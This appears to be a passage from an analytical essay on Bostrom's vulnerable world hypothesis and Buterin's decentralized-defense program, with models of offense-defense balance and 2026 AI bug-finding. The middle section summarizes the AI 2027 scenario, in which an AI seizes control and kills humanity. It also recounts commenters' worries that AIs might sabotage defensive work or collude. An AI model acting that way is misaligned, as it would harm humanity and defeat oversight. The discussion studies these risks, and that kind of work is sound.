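Changing people's motives could help when only a few actors matter, as in a confrontation between two superpowers, but it does little against Type-1 vulnerabilities. Bostrom estimates that halving the apocalyptic residual would reduce the risk by perhaps 5 or 10 percent. Nobody knows whether a future technology would require one attacker, a thousand or a million, so he treats each power of ten as about equally likely. Halving the residual makes a difference only if the required number lies between half the current residual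 and all of it, an interval that covers 0.3 of a power of ten. If the plausible range spans three powers of ten, halving the residual prevents disaster in about 10 percent of cases, and if it spans six, in about 5 percent.

The same problem arises in Type-2b. Suppose an action saves each person a share of their income, but devastates civilization if half the world does it. Bostrom guesses that a saving of less than 1 percent might be enough to tempt half the world. Doubling people's altruism, so that it took 2 percent to tempt them, would avert disaster only if the saving were between 1 and 2 percent.

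Many of these measures could still buy time, as could developing protective technologies before dangerous ones. The value of that time depends on whether protection eventually catches up. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) forecasts that a burst of very rapid technological progress would significantly raise the yearly risk of global catastrophe for many years, but it also observes that technology can protect against such risks as well as create them. If protection does catch up, a delay may get civilization through the dangerous period. If "destruction has the advantage even at technological maturity", as Bostrom thinks possible, the danger has no natural end, and only a permanent change in the default condition would reduce it. Without that change, a yearly risk of 0.9 percent gives a 36 percent chance of disaster within fifty years and a 99 percent chance within five hundred.

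### The High-tech Panopticon

Bostrom describes a "High-tech Panopticon" to show what extremely effective policing might involve. Everyone wears a "freedom tag" around the neck, with cameras and microphones pointing in all directions. The tag uploads encrypted video and sound, and AI software classifies what the wearer's hands are doing and what objects are nearby. If something looks suspicious, the software sends the feed to a "freedom officer" at a "patriot monitoring station". The officer can ask the wearer for an explanation, or send an inspector, a drone or a police unit. Software blurs intimate body parts and can hide faces until an investigation requires them, and other people and programs monitor the officers. People may take the tag off only in places that have adequate sensors. Bostrom says the Orwellian names are intentional, to remind readers of how such a system could be used.

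Bostrom writes that if the cost fell to around $140 per person per year, the system could monitor the whole world for less than 1 percent of world GDP. For 8.3 billion people, that would be about $1.16 trillion a year. World GDP is now roughly $120 trillion at market exchange rates, so the cost would be just under 1 percent. At purchasing power parity, which adjusts for lower prices in poorer countries, world GDP is more than $200 trillion and the cost would be a little over half a percent. When he published the paper in 2019, the cost would have been above 1 percent at market rates, so his claim was correct only at purchasing power parity.

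The arithmetic is correct, but the $140 is an assumption. Spread over a year, it comes to 1.6 cents per person per hour. If all of it paid for officers at $14 an hour, they could watch each person for only ten of the year's 8,760 hours, so software would have to do nearly all the monitoring. The $140 is also an average. In a country with an income of $1,000 per head, it would take 14 percent of income, and richer countries would probably have to pay it, because a gap in monitoring anywhere could be fatal.

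Accuracy is a harder problem than cost. Bostrom suggests that after the loss of a few great cities, the public would probably accept locking up a hundred innocent people for every real plotter. With 8,000 plotters, that is 800,000 innocent people, or about one in 10,000 of the world's population. The system would have to wrongly detain fewer people than that while missing almost no plotters. Bostrom recognizes that its ability to do so depends on the weapon. A year of laboratory work gives the police many chances to notice a plotter, but a bomb that someone can make in an afternoon from household objects gives them very few.

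### How much Bostrom claims

Bostrom does not claim that the hypothesis is true, but he thinks it would be unreasonable to be at all confident that it is false. He says almost nothing about the dangers of a central authority because he considers them well known, and he warns readers not to conclude that he thinks they are minor.

In Bostrom's argument, the police need to be able to suppress acts that nearly everyone condemns, and global institutions need to be able to settle disputes that would otherwise end in devastation. These powers are narrower than "surveillance and world government" suggests. The hypothesis gives no reason to extend them, or to insist that whoever holds them be democratic. Bostrom notes that, as far as the hypothesis is concerned, one superpower strong enough to impose a solution in an emergency would be enough.

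Critics sometimes miss these limits. Maxwell Tabarrok (2022), in *Enlightenment Values in a Vulnerable World*, presented the Panopticon as Bostrom's plan, and a commenter objected that Bostrom had only analyzed it. Tabarrok replied by quoting the paper's summary for policymakers, which is firmer than the main text. There Bostrom writes that a general capacity to deal with inventions that let individuals kill hundreds of millions using easily available materials would require "a system of ubiquitous real-time worldwide surveillance". Both have a point, because Bostrom asserts that general protection would require such a system but does not assert that the protection would justify it.

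### Objections to the hypothesis

In *Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2018), a response to an early version of Bostrom's paper, the economist Robin Hanson doubted that small groups are becoming more dangerous. He had yet to see a data series showing that guns, germs or computer hacking let individuals do ever more damage, though people often say they do. He quoted the writer Kevin Kelly, who claimed in 2012 that a person working alone could kill no more people than one living 2,000 years ago. He also quoted the researcher Anders Sandberg, who found that an index of weapons' lethality rises steeply up to the hydrogen bomb, but that an AK-47 rifle and a nuclear weapon are about equally lethal per dollar.

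The best reply is that a black ball need not be the end point of a trend. A chart of the largest explosions up to 1944 would have given no warning of Hiroshima. Tabarrok, who is no friend of Bostrom's conclusion, shows how little a clean record proves. He estimates that humanity has made between 220 million and a billion inventions without drawing a black ball. On the higher figure, that record is more likely than not only if each batch of 100,000 inventions has at least a 99.993 percent chance of being safe. This sounds reassuring, but if people were making three billion inventions a year by 2200, odds of 99.993 percent per batch would give them only about a 12 percent chance of getting through a single year. (The 99.993 percent is a lower limit on safety, not an estimate, so the real odds could be far better.)

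Still, Hiroshima was bombed by a government with an enormous budget. The lack of a clear trend among small groups is a reason to think Type-1 vulnerabilities are less probable, and on Bostrom's own account, that weakens the case for surveillance proportionally.

Hanson also worries that extreme cases make bad law. We can imagine unlikely disasters that call for more governance and others that call for less, and it may be very hard to weigh one set against the other. Bostrom can answer that he presents only one side and says so. That defends his paper, but it doesn't settle whether the possible disasters, taken together, favor more governance or less.

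Nielsen points out that the vulnerable world hypothesis is not testable in the usual sense, because it concerns all possible future technologies. Even if an invention destroyed civilization, this would not show that destruction had been nearly inevitable. He still thinks that knowledge of fire, pandemics and nuclear weapons can make the hypothesis more or less plausible. Expertise is an unreliable guide here. Admiral William Leahy, who had taught physics and chemistry, said "as an expert in explosives" that the atomic bomb would never go off. Nielsen also imagines a planet with a carbon dioxide atmosphere and sand made of magnesium grains, each with a thin protective coating. Its inhabitants would never have seen a fire, and would think a planet-wide one absurd until they learned enough chemistry to start it. He has done only basic checks of the chemistry, but the example shows how a world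 could be vulnerable without anyone suspecting it.

Nielsen's other criticism is that an invention's danger depends on the conditions around it. Fire is much less dangerous in a city with fire-resistant materials and a fire brigade, and whether a new virus causes a pandemic depends on people's immunity. This is a problem for Bostrom's picture of inventions as balls with fixed colors. It is a weaker objection to the hypothesis itself, because the hypothesis refers to a "set of capabilities" and Bostrom accepts that other technologies can create or remove vulnerabilities.

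*Antidotes.* Tabarrok goes further and argues that if every black ball has an antidote somewhere in the urn, drawing many balls at once makes it more likely that the antidote arrives in time, and faster progress shortens the wait when it doesn't. Vaccines, protective equipment or stronger immune systems might stop an engineered pandemic without any surveillance. A commenter on the essay replied that discovering an antidote is not the same as deploying it. Attackers may need to use a weapon only once, in one place, while a defense may have to work everywhere all the time. Tabarrok answered by defining an antidote as something cheap and powerful enough to counter the danger when both appear together. That definition makes the argument valid, but the argument then assumes that such an antidote exists for every danger, which is the point in dispute. He infers this from the assumption that a technologically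 mature civilization would be stable, which he concedes nobody can say with confidence.

The astronomer Milan Ćirković objects that Bostrom treats invention as essentially random. Ćirković's *Metatechnological mapping and the Ye Wenjie effect* proposes mapping possible technologies and their connections in advance, so that people can find the black balls and leave them in the urn. Bostrom does allow for clues about a ball's color before anyone draws it. The more serious difficulty is that a precise warning can also serve as a recipe, as in the thought experiment about Szilard. Nielsen gives a real example, in which the bomb designer Ted Taylor described in an interview how simple a crude nuclear bomb could be. Some details were left out, but a physicist who read the interview went on to carry out the design. A map of dangerous technologies might therefore need to be guarded as closely as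 the technologies themselves.

Catherine Brewer's *On the vulnerable world hypothesis* (2022) examines Bostrom's premises and the costs of surveillance, and concludes that ubiquitous surveillance worldwide is not a good idea as things stand. One possible doubt about the premises is that Bostrom's "apocalyptic residual" groups together people with different motives. Terrorists with political aims might negotiate, and those who want destruction for its own sake may be too few and too disorganized to succeed. This is a good reason to doubt that 8,000 people would each destroy a city, but it is less reassuring about a pathogen, because one competent person would be enough.

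Ćirković adds that the size of the residual is not fixed. He argues that totalitarian regimes and ideologies radicalize a significant part of it, and names the effect after Ye Wenjie, an astrophysicist in Liu Cixin's novel *The Three-Body Problem* who turns against humanity after Red Guards beat her father to death. Surveillance that drifted toward totalitarianism could then produce more of the people it was meant to catch. Bostrom's calculation about halving the residual also limits this objection. If halving it lowers the risk by only 5 or 10 percent, doubling it should raise the risk by a similarly small amount, unless the new recruits are unusually capable, as an astrophysicist like Ye might be.

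## Why does Buterin favor decentralized defense?

Bostrom looks for ways to stop the few people who would attack an entire civilization. Buterin starts with the people they would attack, and asks how much harder technology could make it to hurt them. In steps, the argument of *My techno-optimism* is:

1. When defense is easier than attack, fewer people die, attackers destroy less, and everyone wastes less time on conflict.
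2. Easy defense also helps open, decentralized governments survive.
3. People can make defense easier by developing the right technologies.
4. Markets will not reliably pick those technologies, so people have to choose them deliberately.
5. People should therefore speed up technologies that favor defense, especially ones that work without a large central actor.

Buterin calls this program d/acc. The "acc" stands for acceleration, and the "d" can stand for defense, decentralization, democracy or differential. "Differential" refers to differential technological development, the older idea of slowing dangerous technologies and speeding up protective ones so that protection arrives first. Buterin says effective altruists can see d/acc as a rebranding of that idea with more emphasis on liberal and democratic values. Bostrom also wants protective technologies to come first, so he and Buterin agree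 on much of the program. They disagree about whether protection could become good enough to make central control unnecessary.

Buterin's argument depends mostly on step 2, for which he gives two reasons. First, a small, free community can stay that way if it is hard to conquer. Second, groups are bad at deciding together whom to punish. His example is Gitcoin Grants, which funds projects in the Ethereum community through a formula that favors those with many small donors. In one round, some of the highest earners were Twitter influencers whom part of the community disliked. Buterin proposed letting people pay to reduce a project's funding in the next round, and "lots of people hated it". He concluded that communities find it much harder to respond to harm than to reward good work, and that this is why even democratic organizations often leave decisions about harm to a central board.

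Defensive technology lets a community avoid some of these decisions. If computers are secure, nobody has to invade people's privacy to track down every hacker, and if vaccines arrive quickly, nobody has to pursue the people who spread a disease. One quarrel over grants is weak evidence about human psychology, but the mechanism is plausible, and it applies even to communities that face no risk of invasion.

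For steps 3 and 4, Buterin points to environmental problems that people solved on purpose. The ozone layer is recovering because governments agreed to protect it in the Montreal Protocol, and solar panels became cheap after decades of research that companies and governments funded out of concern about the climate. These cases are better evidence for deliberate choice than for decentralization, since the Montreal Protocol is a binding treaty. They also involved harms slow enough for people to correct after noticing them, and a pathogen that killed billions within months would leave no time for that.

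### Does terrain explain his historical examples?

Buterin's evidence that easy defense protects freedom comes mainly from geography. Switzerland gives great power to its provinces, settles major questions by referendum, and has a president many locals cannot name. He credits its survival to skillful politics and its mountains. He also cites Zomia, the highlands of Southeast Asia where peoples without states kept their independence for centuries. He contrasts both with the open Eurasian steppe, which he calls "the exact opposite of a governance utopia". Water protects island states as mountains protect Switzerland and Zomia. He thinks the ideal is easy trade and difficult invasion.

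Mountains explain only part of the Swiss case. Most Swiss people live on the plateau north of the Alps, which French armies overran in 1798 before imposing a centralized republic. In 1815 the great powers recognized Swiss neutrality because it suited them. During the Second World War the army planned to retreat into the Alps if Germany invaded, which would have protected the mountain passes and abandoned most of the population.

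Other countries show that difficult terrain is neither sufficient nor necessary for free government. Ethiopia's highlands helped it defeat an Italian invasion in 1896, but emperors ruled the country until 1974. Japan is an island country, but the Tokugawa shoguns forbade their subjects to travel abroad and tightly restricted foreign trade. Denmark is flat and fell to Germany within hours in 1940, but it is one of the most democratic countries in the world. Without mountains like Switzerland's, Cossack communities on the steppe relied on mobility for defense, and they elected their leaders and took in runaway serfs.

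Zomia is the most informative example. In *The Art of Not Being Governed*, the anthropologist and political scientist James C. Scott argued that many hill peoples descended from people who had fled the taxes, conscription and slavery of the valley kingdoms. They grew root crops that officials could not easily find or seize, moved often, and kept their social structures loose. Hills are therefore associated with freedom partly because of who chose to live there. But Scott also wrote that his account largely stops applying after the Second World War, when roads, aircraft and telephones let states reach the hills. The terrain stayed the same but became easier to control, and the independence disappeared. This is better evidence for Buterin's step 2 than a comparison between Switzerland and the steppe, because those places differ in almost every other way too.

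The examples suggest that difficult terrain can help people govern themselves but doesn't ensure that they will. Buterin wants the kind of defense found in Switzerland and Zomia, not the kind medieval lords had in their castles, so he accepts that something besides the ease of defense matters.

Buterin also thinks that natural protection against despots is disappearing. A Chinese proverb, "the sky is high, the emperor is far away", describes how distance and limited attention once restrained them. Modern transport has made distance less of an obstacle, and Buterin fears that AI will remove the limit on attention, because software can watch everyone at once. New defenses would have to provide the protection that geography once did.

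### The four fields of defense

Buterin divides defensive technology into the world of atoms and the world of bits. The world of atoms contains large-scale physical defense and biological defense. He divides the world of bits by whether reasonable people can easily agree on who the attacker is. If they can, as when someone breaks into a digital wallet, he calls it cyber defense, and if they can't, information defense. (He admits that some technologies are hard to classify as offensive or defensive, and some critics deny that technologies have an inherent balance at all.)

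**Large-scale physical defense.** Buterin considers resilient infrastructure more underrated than missile shields, because most deaths in a nuclear war would probably come from broken supply chains. For example, a house with solar panels and batteries can keep its lights and refrigerator running when the grid fails. To black out a city of such houses, an attacker must disable thousands of systems instead of a few power stations. Another of his examples, the Starlink satellite network, kept Ukraine connected during the war even though a single company runs it, which shows that a technology can be resilient without being decentralized.

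**Biological defense.** Filters and ultraviolet lamps remove or inactivate viruses in indoor air, and any building's owner can install them. An engineered virus may carry no sign of its maker, in which case threats of punishment would not deter an attack, but filters and lamps would still work. *d/acc* describes an imagined outbreak in 2042 in which, at first, most people rely on clean air alone. Pocket testers detect the virus, and about 60 percent of people wear a mask when the tester beeps and stay home if they are infected. Each case then leads to fewer than one new case on average, and the outbreak ends within two months without any mandates. The difficulty is getting filters installed widely enough, since someone with clean air at home can still catch the virus on a bus. Governments have usually achieved wide adoption of safety equipment through building codes.

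In cyber defense, a zero-knowledge proof lets people prove a fact about themselves without revealing anything else. Suppose a website wants to allow one account per French citizen. The French government has already digitally signed the data in each passport. A visitor's phone can produce a mathematical proof that it holds data with a valid French signature, along with a code that is always the same for that passport on that website. The site can reject a second account with the same code, but it never learns the visitor's name. No central service has to vouch for the visitor at sign-up, although the site still trusts France to issue only one passport per person.

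**Information defense.** Community Notes adds corrections to misleading posts on the social network X, formerly Twitter. Users write and rate the notes, and an algorithm favors those that people across the political spectrum approve of, so a note with a thousand supporters from one side can lose to one with fewer supporters from both. No editor decides what is true, although the company could switch the system off.

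In three of these four fields, the technology shifts trust but doesn't remove the need for it, because a company or government still controls some part that users depend on. Buterin would still consider this better than a central authority that watches everyone. But strength in one field may not make up for weakness in another, and he does not claim that all four can become equally strong.

### Advanced AI and the polls

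Advanced AI is the hardest case for Buterin's program. He thinks that many plans for making it safe lead toward a minimal world government, such as a multinational consortium with the sole right to build superintelligent AI. He doubts that people would trust any institution with so much power. As evidence, *My techno-optimism* reports nine informal polls on three social media platforms about three possible monopolists: a corporation, a government and a multinational body. Respondents chose between giving one group a ten-year head start on highly advanced AI and delaying it for everyone by ten years. Delay won every poll, seven of them by at least two to one.

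The polls were small, and the respondents were self-selected followers of a co-founder of a decentralized currency, so they probably distrust monopolies more than most people do. The nine polls also had overlapping audiences, so their results are not independent. The question left out how anyone would enforce the delay. A worldwide ten-year ban would need inspectors and penalties in every country able to build advanced AI, and some of the people who voted for delay might have objected to that. The results do suggest that this audience cared little about who held the monopoly, which weakens the hope that a better-designed consortium would win them over.

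The usual alternative to a monopoly is to have many companies develop many AIs, so that none becomes far stronger than the rest. Buterin calls this "an inherently unstable equilibrium". He has tried to maintain a similar balance within Ethereum, where the network is safer if no single program runs most of the computers that validate transactions. The share of the leading program, Prysm, fell from above 70 percent to under 45 percent, but only because people worked at it. He thinks the strongest superintelligent AI could improve itself and pull further ahead, with humans too weak to restore the balance, and that people might end up as the AIs' pets even if the balance held.

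Buterin argues that someone will eventually build superintelligence unless a world government can find and stop every small group with a few processors. His view here is close to Bostrom's account of what prevention would require, but he would rather change what humans are able to do. He would prefer that humans merge with AI gradually, first through tools that keep a person involved at each step, then through brain-computer interfaces, and eventually perhaps by uploading minds to computers.

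### What goes wrong when one part is missing

Buterin thinks the strongest criticism of his 2023 essay came from people who worry about AI safety. They said that building good defenses might work if strong AI were fifty years away, but that it might be only three. In response, *d/acc* offers two temporary ways to slow AI, legal liability and a pause on computing hardware, and explains why "decentralized", "defensive" and "acceleration" belong together.

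Without its focus on defense, Buterin's program would rapidly spread powerful technology to everyone. That may prevent one particular group from taking over, but if attack is easy, it creates a constant risk of catastrophe. Someone might also offer protection and then stay in power permanently. This argument resembles Bostrom's, and Buterin directs it at people in his own camp who are enthusiastic about decentralized AI and pay little attention to what it makes easier.

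Defense that isn't decentralized relies on a central authority, which Buterin considers a source of risk itself. He says the World Health Organization took years to acknowledge that Covid spreads through the air. An error by an authority that everyone follows affects the whole world, not just one doctor's patients. He adds that centralization is a matter of degree, and that a milder form, secrecy about how companies make vaccines or food, already does harm.

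A program without "acceleration" would try to slow technology down. Buterin thinks even short delays sacrifice large benefits, because growth has done so much good, and that restraint is unstable because whoever cheats gets ahead. He accepts that nuclear non-proliferation has succeeded so far, but he does not expect such strategies to work forever. This is the weakest of his three arguments, because a strategy that lasts only a few decades could still be valuable if it gives defenders time to prepare. His own support for a temporary hardware pause relies on the same reasoning about buying time.

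Decentralized defense may also be hard to fund. A company can charge for a service it controls, but d/acc tries to eliminate such points of control, so many of its best projects would have no obvious source of income. Buterin therefore spends a good part of the essay on new ways to fund open-source work that benefits everybody. If these methods fail, defenses may arrive late because nobody could profit from building them.

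Others have similar programs. In *Gaming the Future* (2022), Allison Duettmann, Mark Miller and Christine Peterson, all associated with the nonprofit Foresight Institute, propose voluntary cooperation and secure computing so that many humans and AIs can coexist without one dominant power. The economist Glen Weyl and others advocate "plurality", which emphasizes tools for democratic cooperation across social divides.

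### The AI 2027 exchange

In April 2025, former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, blogger Scott Alexander and others published *AI 2027*, a scenario in which superhuman AI arrives in 2027. In its darker ending, an AI called Consensus-1 gains control of the world. In mid-2030 it releases a dozen quietly spreading biological weapons, activates them with a chemical spray, and hunts down the survivors with drones. Buterin wrote a response that July. Kokotajlo (2025) reposted it on LessWrong and answered it point by point in *Vitalik's Response to AI 2027*.

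Buterin mainly objects that the scenario gives the leading AI almost unlimited powers while everyone else's defenses barely improve. Yet the scenario also includes cures for cancer and aging by 2029. He argues that if the strongest AI can cover fields and forests with factories by 2030, the second-strongest should be able to put sensors, lamps and filters into buildings.

Buterin gives rough figures for biological defense. Better air might cut transmission by a factor of 4, immediate warnings to infected people by 3, and a simple boost to the airways' immune defenses by 1.5. If these effects multiply, they would cut transmission by a factor of 18. One measles patient infects about 12 to 18 others in a population without immunity, so a cut that large would bring the number to 1 or lower, and outbreaks would die out. But Buterin puts the combined factor at 10 to 20 and says this would stop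 even measles. At 10, each measles case would still cause at least 1.2 new ones, and the disease would spread. His claim holds only near the top of his range, though he expects future technology to do better.

Buterin thinks an attacker with exclusive access to a bug-finding AI would have the advantage for a while. Once such tools are widely available, developers can run them before releasing their software, leaving attackers little to exploit. To resist persuasion, people could use their own AI advisers, which need not be quite as capable as the persuader. He does not expect these defenses to work perfectly, but a high chance that an attack would partly fail might be enough to deter an AI that already had a comfortable position.

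Kokotajlo and other commenters replied mainly that nobody independent would be left to build these defenses. In Kokotajlo's picture of 2028, the leading companies absorb, partner with or crush their competitors, so the second-strongest AI is an ally of the strongest or no longer exists. The remaining AIs could advertise many defensive projects while neglecting the ones that would stop the AIs themselves. He also feared that a six-month lead would be too large to overcome.

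Abram Demski, an AI alignment researcher, doubted that having more companies would help, since they would train AIs with similar methods and data. If each of ten AIs independently has a 50 percent chance of being hostile, the chance that all ten are hostile is about 0.1 percent. If they share a flaw, so that either all ten are hostile or none are, that chance rises to 50 percent, even if ten different companies own them.

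Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent writer on the dangers of AI, asked why nobody had built an AI to talk people out of psychosis induced by other AIs. His question is a reason to doubt that useful defenses appear on time, though such an AI may still be possible.

Some commenters were more hopeful. Tom Davidson, who studies how AI might transform the economy, thought a six-month lead mattered less when building physical infrastructure takes years. He also suggested that a company could test for sabotage by asking both its AI and human experts for the fifty most promising defensive projects. A good idea missing from the AI's list would be suspicious. Kokotajlo replied that, similarly, outside experts could list ten reforms OpenAI should make to prevent a concentration of power, and the company would probably not be carrying out any of them, but few people would take this as proof of bad intentions.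 Lukas Finnveden replied that pressure from everyone in a company would have more effect than pressure from a few critics, but warned that several hostile AIs might cooperate and share the gains.

Kokotajlo conceded that hostility to open-source AI is risky, that building one dominant AI is not the only path, and that real events would probably be messier than the scenario. He also shared Buterin's preference for protecting potential victims over hunting potential attackers, but he argued that protection is not always possible. He gave the example of murder, which society deals with by catching murderers because giving everyone body armor is not feasible. He thinks offense generally beats defense in AI, so he wants international regulation of its development. He compared the authority this would need to that of the UN Security Council.

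In *My techno-optimism* (2023), Buterin argued that easy defense protects decentralization. In his reply to *AI 2027*, defense also depends on decentralization already existing, because filters and bug-finders protect people only if someone other than the attacker builds and controls them. A world with many capable defenders may therefore keep them, but one that loses them may be unable to get them back. In that case, the timing of AI progress matters as much as the eventual balance between viruses and filters.

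### Do fast progress and physics favor attack?

The faster AI improves, the more advantage a lead of a given length provides. If AI capabilities double every year, a six-month lead makes the leader about 1.4 times as capable as its rival. If they double every month, the same lead makes it 64 times as capable. A defender could hold this lead, but an attacker can strike as soon as it is ahead, whereas a defender may first have to install equipment in millions of buildings.

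Another worry is that destruction is physically easier than protection, which is true in some cases but not all. A house takes months to build and an hour to burn, because very few arrangements of its materials make a house and almost all others make rubble. With encryption, however, each extra bit in the key adds almost no work for the defender and doubles the number of keys an attacker must try. At a trillion guesses a second, trying every 128-bit key would take about ten billion billion years.

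That protection lasts only until someone finds a shortcut, and AI has become good at mathematics. Buterin has warned that AI could weaken the cryptography that protects digital assets, private messages and blockchains (Ishtiaque, 2026, *AI Could Weaken Ethereum Security as Cryptographic Risks Grow, Vitalik Buterin Warns*). By December, the US government and eight large technology companies were urging a rapid move to post-quantum cryptography, which is meant to withstand attacks by quantum computers (Mowshowitz, 2026, *AI #197*). Buterin's optimism about computer security in 2025 concerned software errors, but even flawless software is no help if its cipher is broken. Defenders can switch to new ciphers, but they cannot protect messages that an attacker has already copied. The episode is a setback for the view that cyberspace naturally favors defense, though how serious depends on how well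 the new ciphers resist attack.

### Buterin's position in late 2026

*Vitalik Buterin on Human Agency in the AI Era* (Buterin, Dew and Pande, 2026), an interview published in May, discusses "sanctuary technology", meaning systems that provide safety and coordination without taking away individual freedom. By November, in *Contra Scott on SURA*, Buterin (2026) was arguing against people who share many of his fears. He criticizes what Scott Alexander calls "plan C", in which AI companies that take safety seriously extend their lead over the others, pause together when AI is about to become dangerous, and concentrate on making one system safe. They release it just before their rivals catch up.

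Buterin bases his objection on Alexander's own earlier idea that honest debate is an "asymmetric weapon" because it works better for people who are right, whereas violence works equally well for anyone. A lead in AI is useful to whoever holds it, so in these terms it is a symmetric weapon. In *d/acc*, Buterin had similarly asked for tools that are naturally better at building and protecting than at destroying. EconoTimes' *Vitalik Buterin Calls for AI Safeguards Beyond One Company* (2026) summarizes a further objection, that if several laboratories followed plan C, each might see the others as a threat and race harder, creating a security dilemma among companies. Buterin says he has only "medium confidence" in all of this.

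Alexander replied that he would prefer a pause by everyone, including governments. But if bargaining fails, he does not think the better side should surrender. He compared that to asking Ukraine to disband its army because war is evil. In *Better Analogies to Joining the AI Race*, Pace (2026) answered with a comparison in which Mexican drug cartels arm themselves to overthrow the government, and a group of citizens arms itself to do so first, promising to restore democracy afterwards. Unlike Pace's comparison, Alexander's assumes that a victory by the better side would be safe for everyone else. Whether it would be depends on whether a company with a lead could make its AI safe in the time the lead provides.

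EconoTimes reports that, as an alternative, Buterin favors public access to AI models, together with widely distributed defenses, cryptographic checks and international oversight. His earlier criticism of decentralization without defense applies most to public access, because publishing a model helps attackers as well as defenders. It makes people safer only if defenders gain more from the model and have time to use it.

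## Is the balance fixed by technology, or can it be changed?

Buterin's program assumes that people can make defense easier by choosing what to invent and build. If they can, the argument "offense dominates, so we need central control" leaves out the option of changing the balance. The balance would also depend partly on earlier policies, so it could not by itself determine which policy should come next. If technology alone fixed the balance, people could only find out which side it favors and choose institutions that suit it.

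### Building defenses first

In *Existential Risks* (2002), Bostrom proposed differential technological development, which means slowing dangerous technologies and speeding up protective ones. He proposed it because he thought bans probably couldn't stop a feasible technology with large commercial potential, at least in a world with many independent powers and little surveillance. A ban that is sometimes broken may be good enough for chemicals that damage the ozone layer, since a few violations do little harm, but not for tiny machines that copy themselves in the wild, since a single release could be fatal. Even when a ban would fail, people can still influence how fast technologies arrive and in what order.

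The order in which inventions arrive matters even if people eventually build all of them. Suppose an engineered virus becomes possible in 2040 and a vaccine against it in 2050, and each year between them carries a 0.9 percent chance of disaster. The total risk is about 9 percent. If funders bring the vaccine forward to 2048 and regulators delay the virus until 2046, the gap shrinks to two years and the risk to about 2 percent. Both inventions exist by 2050 in either case. Bostrom later added that timing determines what kind of society an invention arrives in. If societies are getting better at handling dangerous inventions, that is a reason to delay the worst ones.

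The idea of spreading defenses to prevent war is ancient. In *Differential Technology Development*, Sandberg describes the Mohists, a school of thinkers in China's Warring States era who developed and taught defensive warfare to make aggression impractical. The era still ended with one state, Qin, conquering the others.

Sandbrink, Hobbs and colleagues (2022) elaborated the principle in *Differential technology development*. They model it on climate policy, in which governments promote low-emission technologies to reduce the harm from other technologies. A technology can reduce risk by defending against a danger, as vaccines do, by making another technology safer, or by replacing it, as solar power replaces coal. They present the principle as one consideration among several, useful only if people can anticipate a technology's effects and influence its timing, both of which they think are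 sometimes possible.

It is often hard to predict how technology will affect the offense-defense balance. In *Artificial Intelligence, Foresight, and the Offense-Defense Balance*, Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019) give the example that most analysts failed to foresee the trench warfare of the First World War.

Differential development doesn't favor decentralization by itself. Bostrom's 2002 paper listed surveillance among the technologies worth promoting, while Buterin would mostly leave it out. Slowing a technology also takes more power than speeding one up. One laboratory can develop a vaccine, but delaying a weapon requires cooperation from everyone able to build it. In the same paper, Bostrom argued that if some states refused to regulate a sufficiently dangerous form of nanotechnology, the others should be ready to use force.

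### How growing investment changes the balance

The balance can change without any new kind of weapon. Garfinkel and Dafoe found that more investment by both sides often helps the attacker at first and the defender later. They call this offensive-then-defensive scaling.

Their model of an invasion illustrates this. Suppose a border has ten crossing points, each with room for 1,000 attackers, and the attacker loses two soldiers for every defender it meets. The defender doesn't know where the attack will come, so it spreads its army evenly. If each side has 1,000 soldiers, the attacker sends them all to one point, meets 100 defenders and gets 800 soldiers through. With 3,000 on each side, it attacks three points, meets 300 defenders at each and gets 1,200 through in total. With 5,000 on each side, it attacks five points, meets 500 defenders at each and gets nobody through. Increasing both armies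 equally therefore helps the attacker at first, but eventually the defender has enough soldiers to stop an attack at any point.

Software can follow the same pattern. Suppose a program has 100 flaws, and an attacker and a defender each find any given flaw with probability x, independently of each other. The defender patches what it finds. On average the attacker finds 100x flaws, and the defender has missed a share 1 − x of them, so the number open to attack is

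100x(1 − x)

Suppose a program has 100 flaws, and an attacker and a defender each independently find a fraction x of them. The attacker can expect to find 100x(1 − x) flaws that the defender has missed, which is 9 when x = 0.1, 25 when x = 0.5, and 9 when x = 0.9. If both sides' tools improve equally, the attacker benefits until each side finds half the flaws, and the defender benefits after that.

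The effort needed for an attack changes in a similar way. Suppose a system has 100 flaws and, as in Garfinkel and Dafoe's model, the number found is proportional to effort. When the defender has found 50 flaws, an attacker needs to find only two to expect one that still works, which takes a twenty-fifth of the defender's effort. When the defender has found 90, the attacker needs to find ten, which takes a ninth of the defender's effort. When the defender has found 99, the attacker needs to find all 100.

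That is a large improvement for the defender, but it may not be enough if a single open flaw lets the attacker in. Even when both sides find 99 percent of the flaws, there is a 63 percent chance that at least one is open.

The result depends on the number of flaws being finite, on developers not adding new ones too quickly, and on defenders patching promptly. It depends less on the two sides searching independently, because if both sides' tools tend to find the same flaws, the defender can patch the ones the attacker would have used.

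Missile defense has no later stage in which defense catches up. If each interceptor has a 90 percent chance of stopping one missile, ten interceptors facing ten missiles let one through on average, and 1,000 facing 1,000 let about 100 through. To catch up, the defender would have to block every possible path to the target. Garfinkel and Dafoe doubt this is feasible because so many interceptors would get in one another's way. They find it more plausible that defensive drones could do this, since drones can hover, coordinate and stop several attackers in turn.

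### AI and software flaws in 2026

The use of AI to find security flaws tested this model in 2026. In April, a new version of the Firefox browser fixed 271 flaws that Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic AI model, had found. Two versions earlier, a search with an older AI model had led to 22 fixes. Mozilla's *The zero-days are numbered* (2026) described software security as having favored offense until then, because developers could not search all their code and an attacker needed only one flaw. Mozilla expected this to change because "the defects are finite". It had seen no flaw that an elite human researcher could not have found, which is some evidence that better AI models are not uncovering an endless supply of new kinds of flaws.

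Mozilla controls its own code and can send updates to its users, but many open-source projects depend on volunteers. By late May, according to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), Mythos Preview had found an estimated 6,202 serious flaws in more than 1,000 open-source projects. Anthropic had reported about 530 serious flaws to maintainers, who had patched 75, or 14 percent. Some maintainers had asked Anthropic to slow down. Anthropic said that most reports were still within the usual 90-day period for fixing a flaw and that it had probably missed some patches, but it acknowledged a shortage of people to do the work.

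The security expert Bruce Schneier had identified this condition in advance on his blog, Schneier on Security. *Claude Mythos Has Found 271 Zero-Days in Firefox* (2026) agreed that the technology favors defenders, assuming they can write patches and get them to users quickly. In June, *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update* (2026) noted that almost none of the flaws had been patched and objected that Anthropic was withholding the details needed to understand why.

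Slow patching can remove the defender's later advantage. If defenders patch only a share p of the flaws they find before attackers can use them, the number open to attack becomes 100x(1 − px), which peaks at x = 1/(2p). If p is below one half, the peak lies beyond x = 1, so every improvement in search tools helps the attacker.

| Share of flaws each side finds | Open flaws if defenders patch all they find | If they patch half | If they patch 14 percent |
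|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 9 | 10 | 10 |
| 50% | 25 | 38 | 47 |
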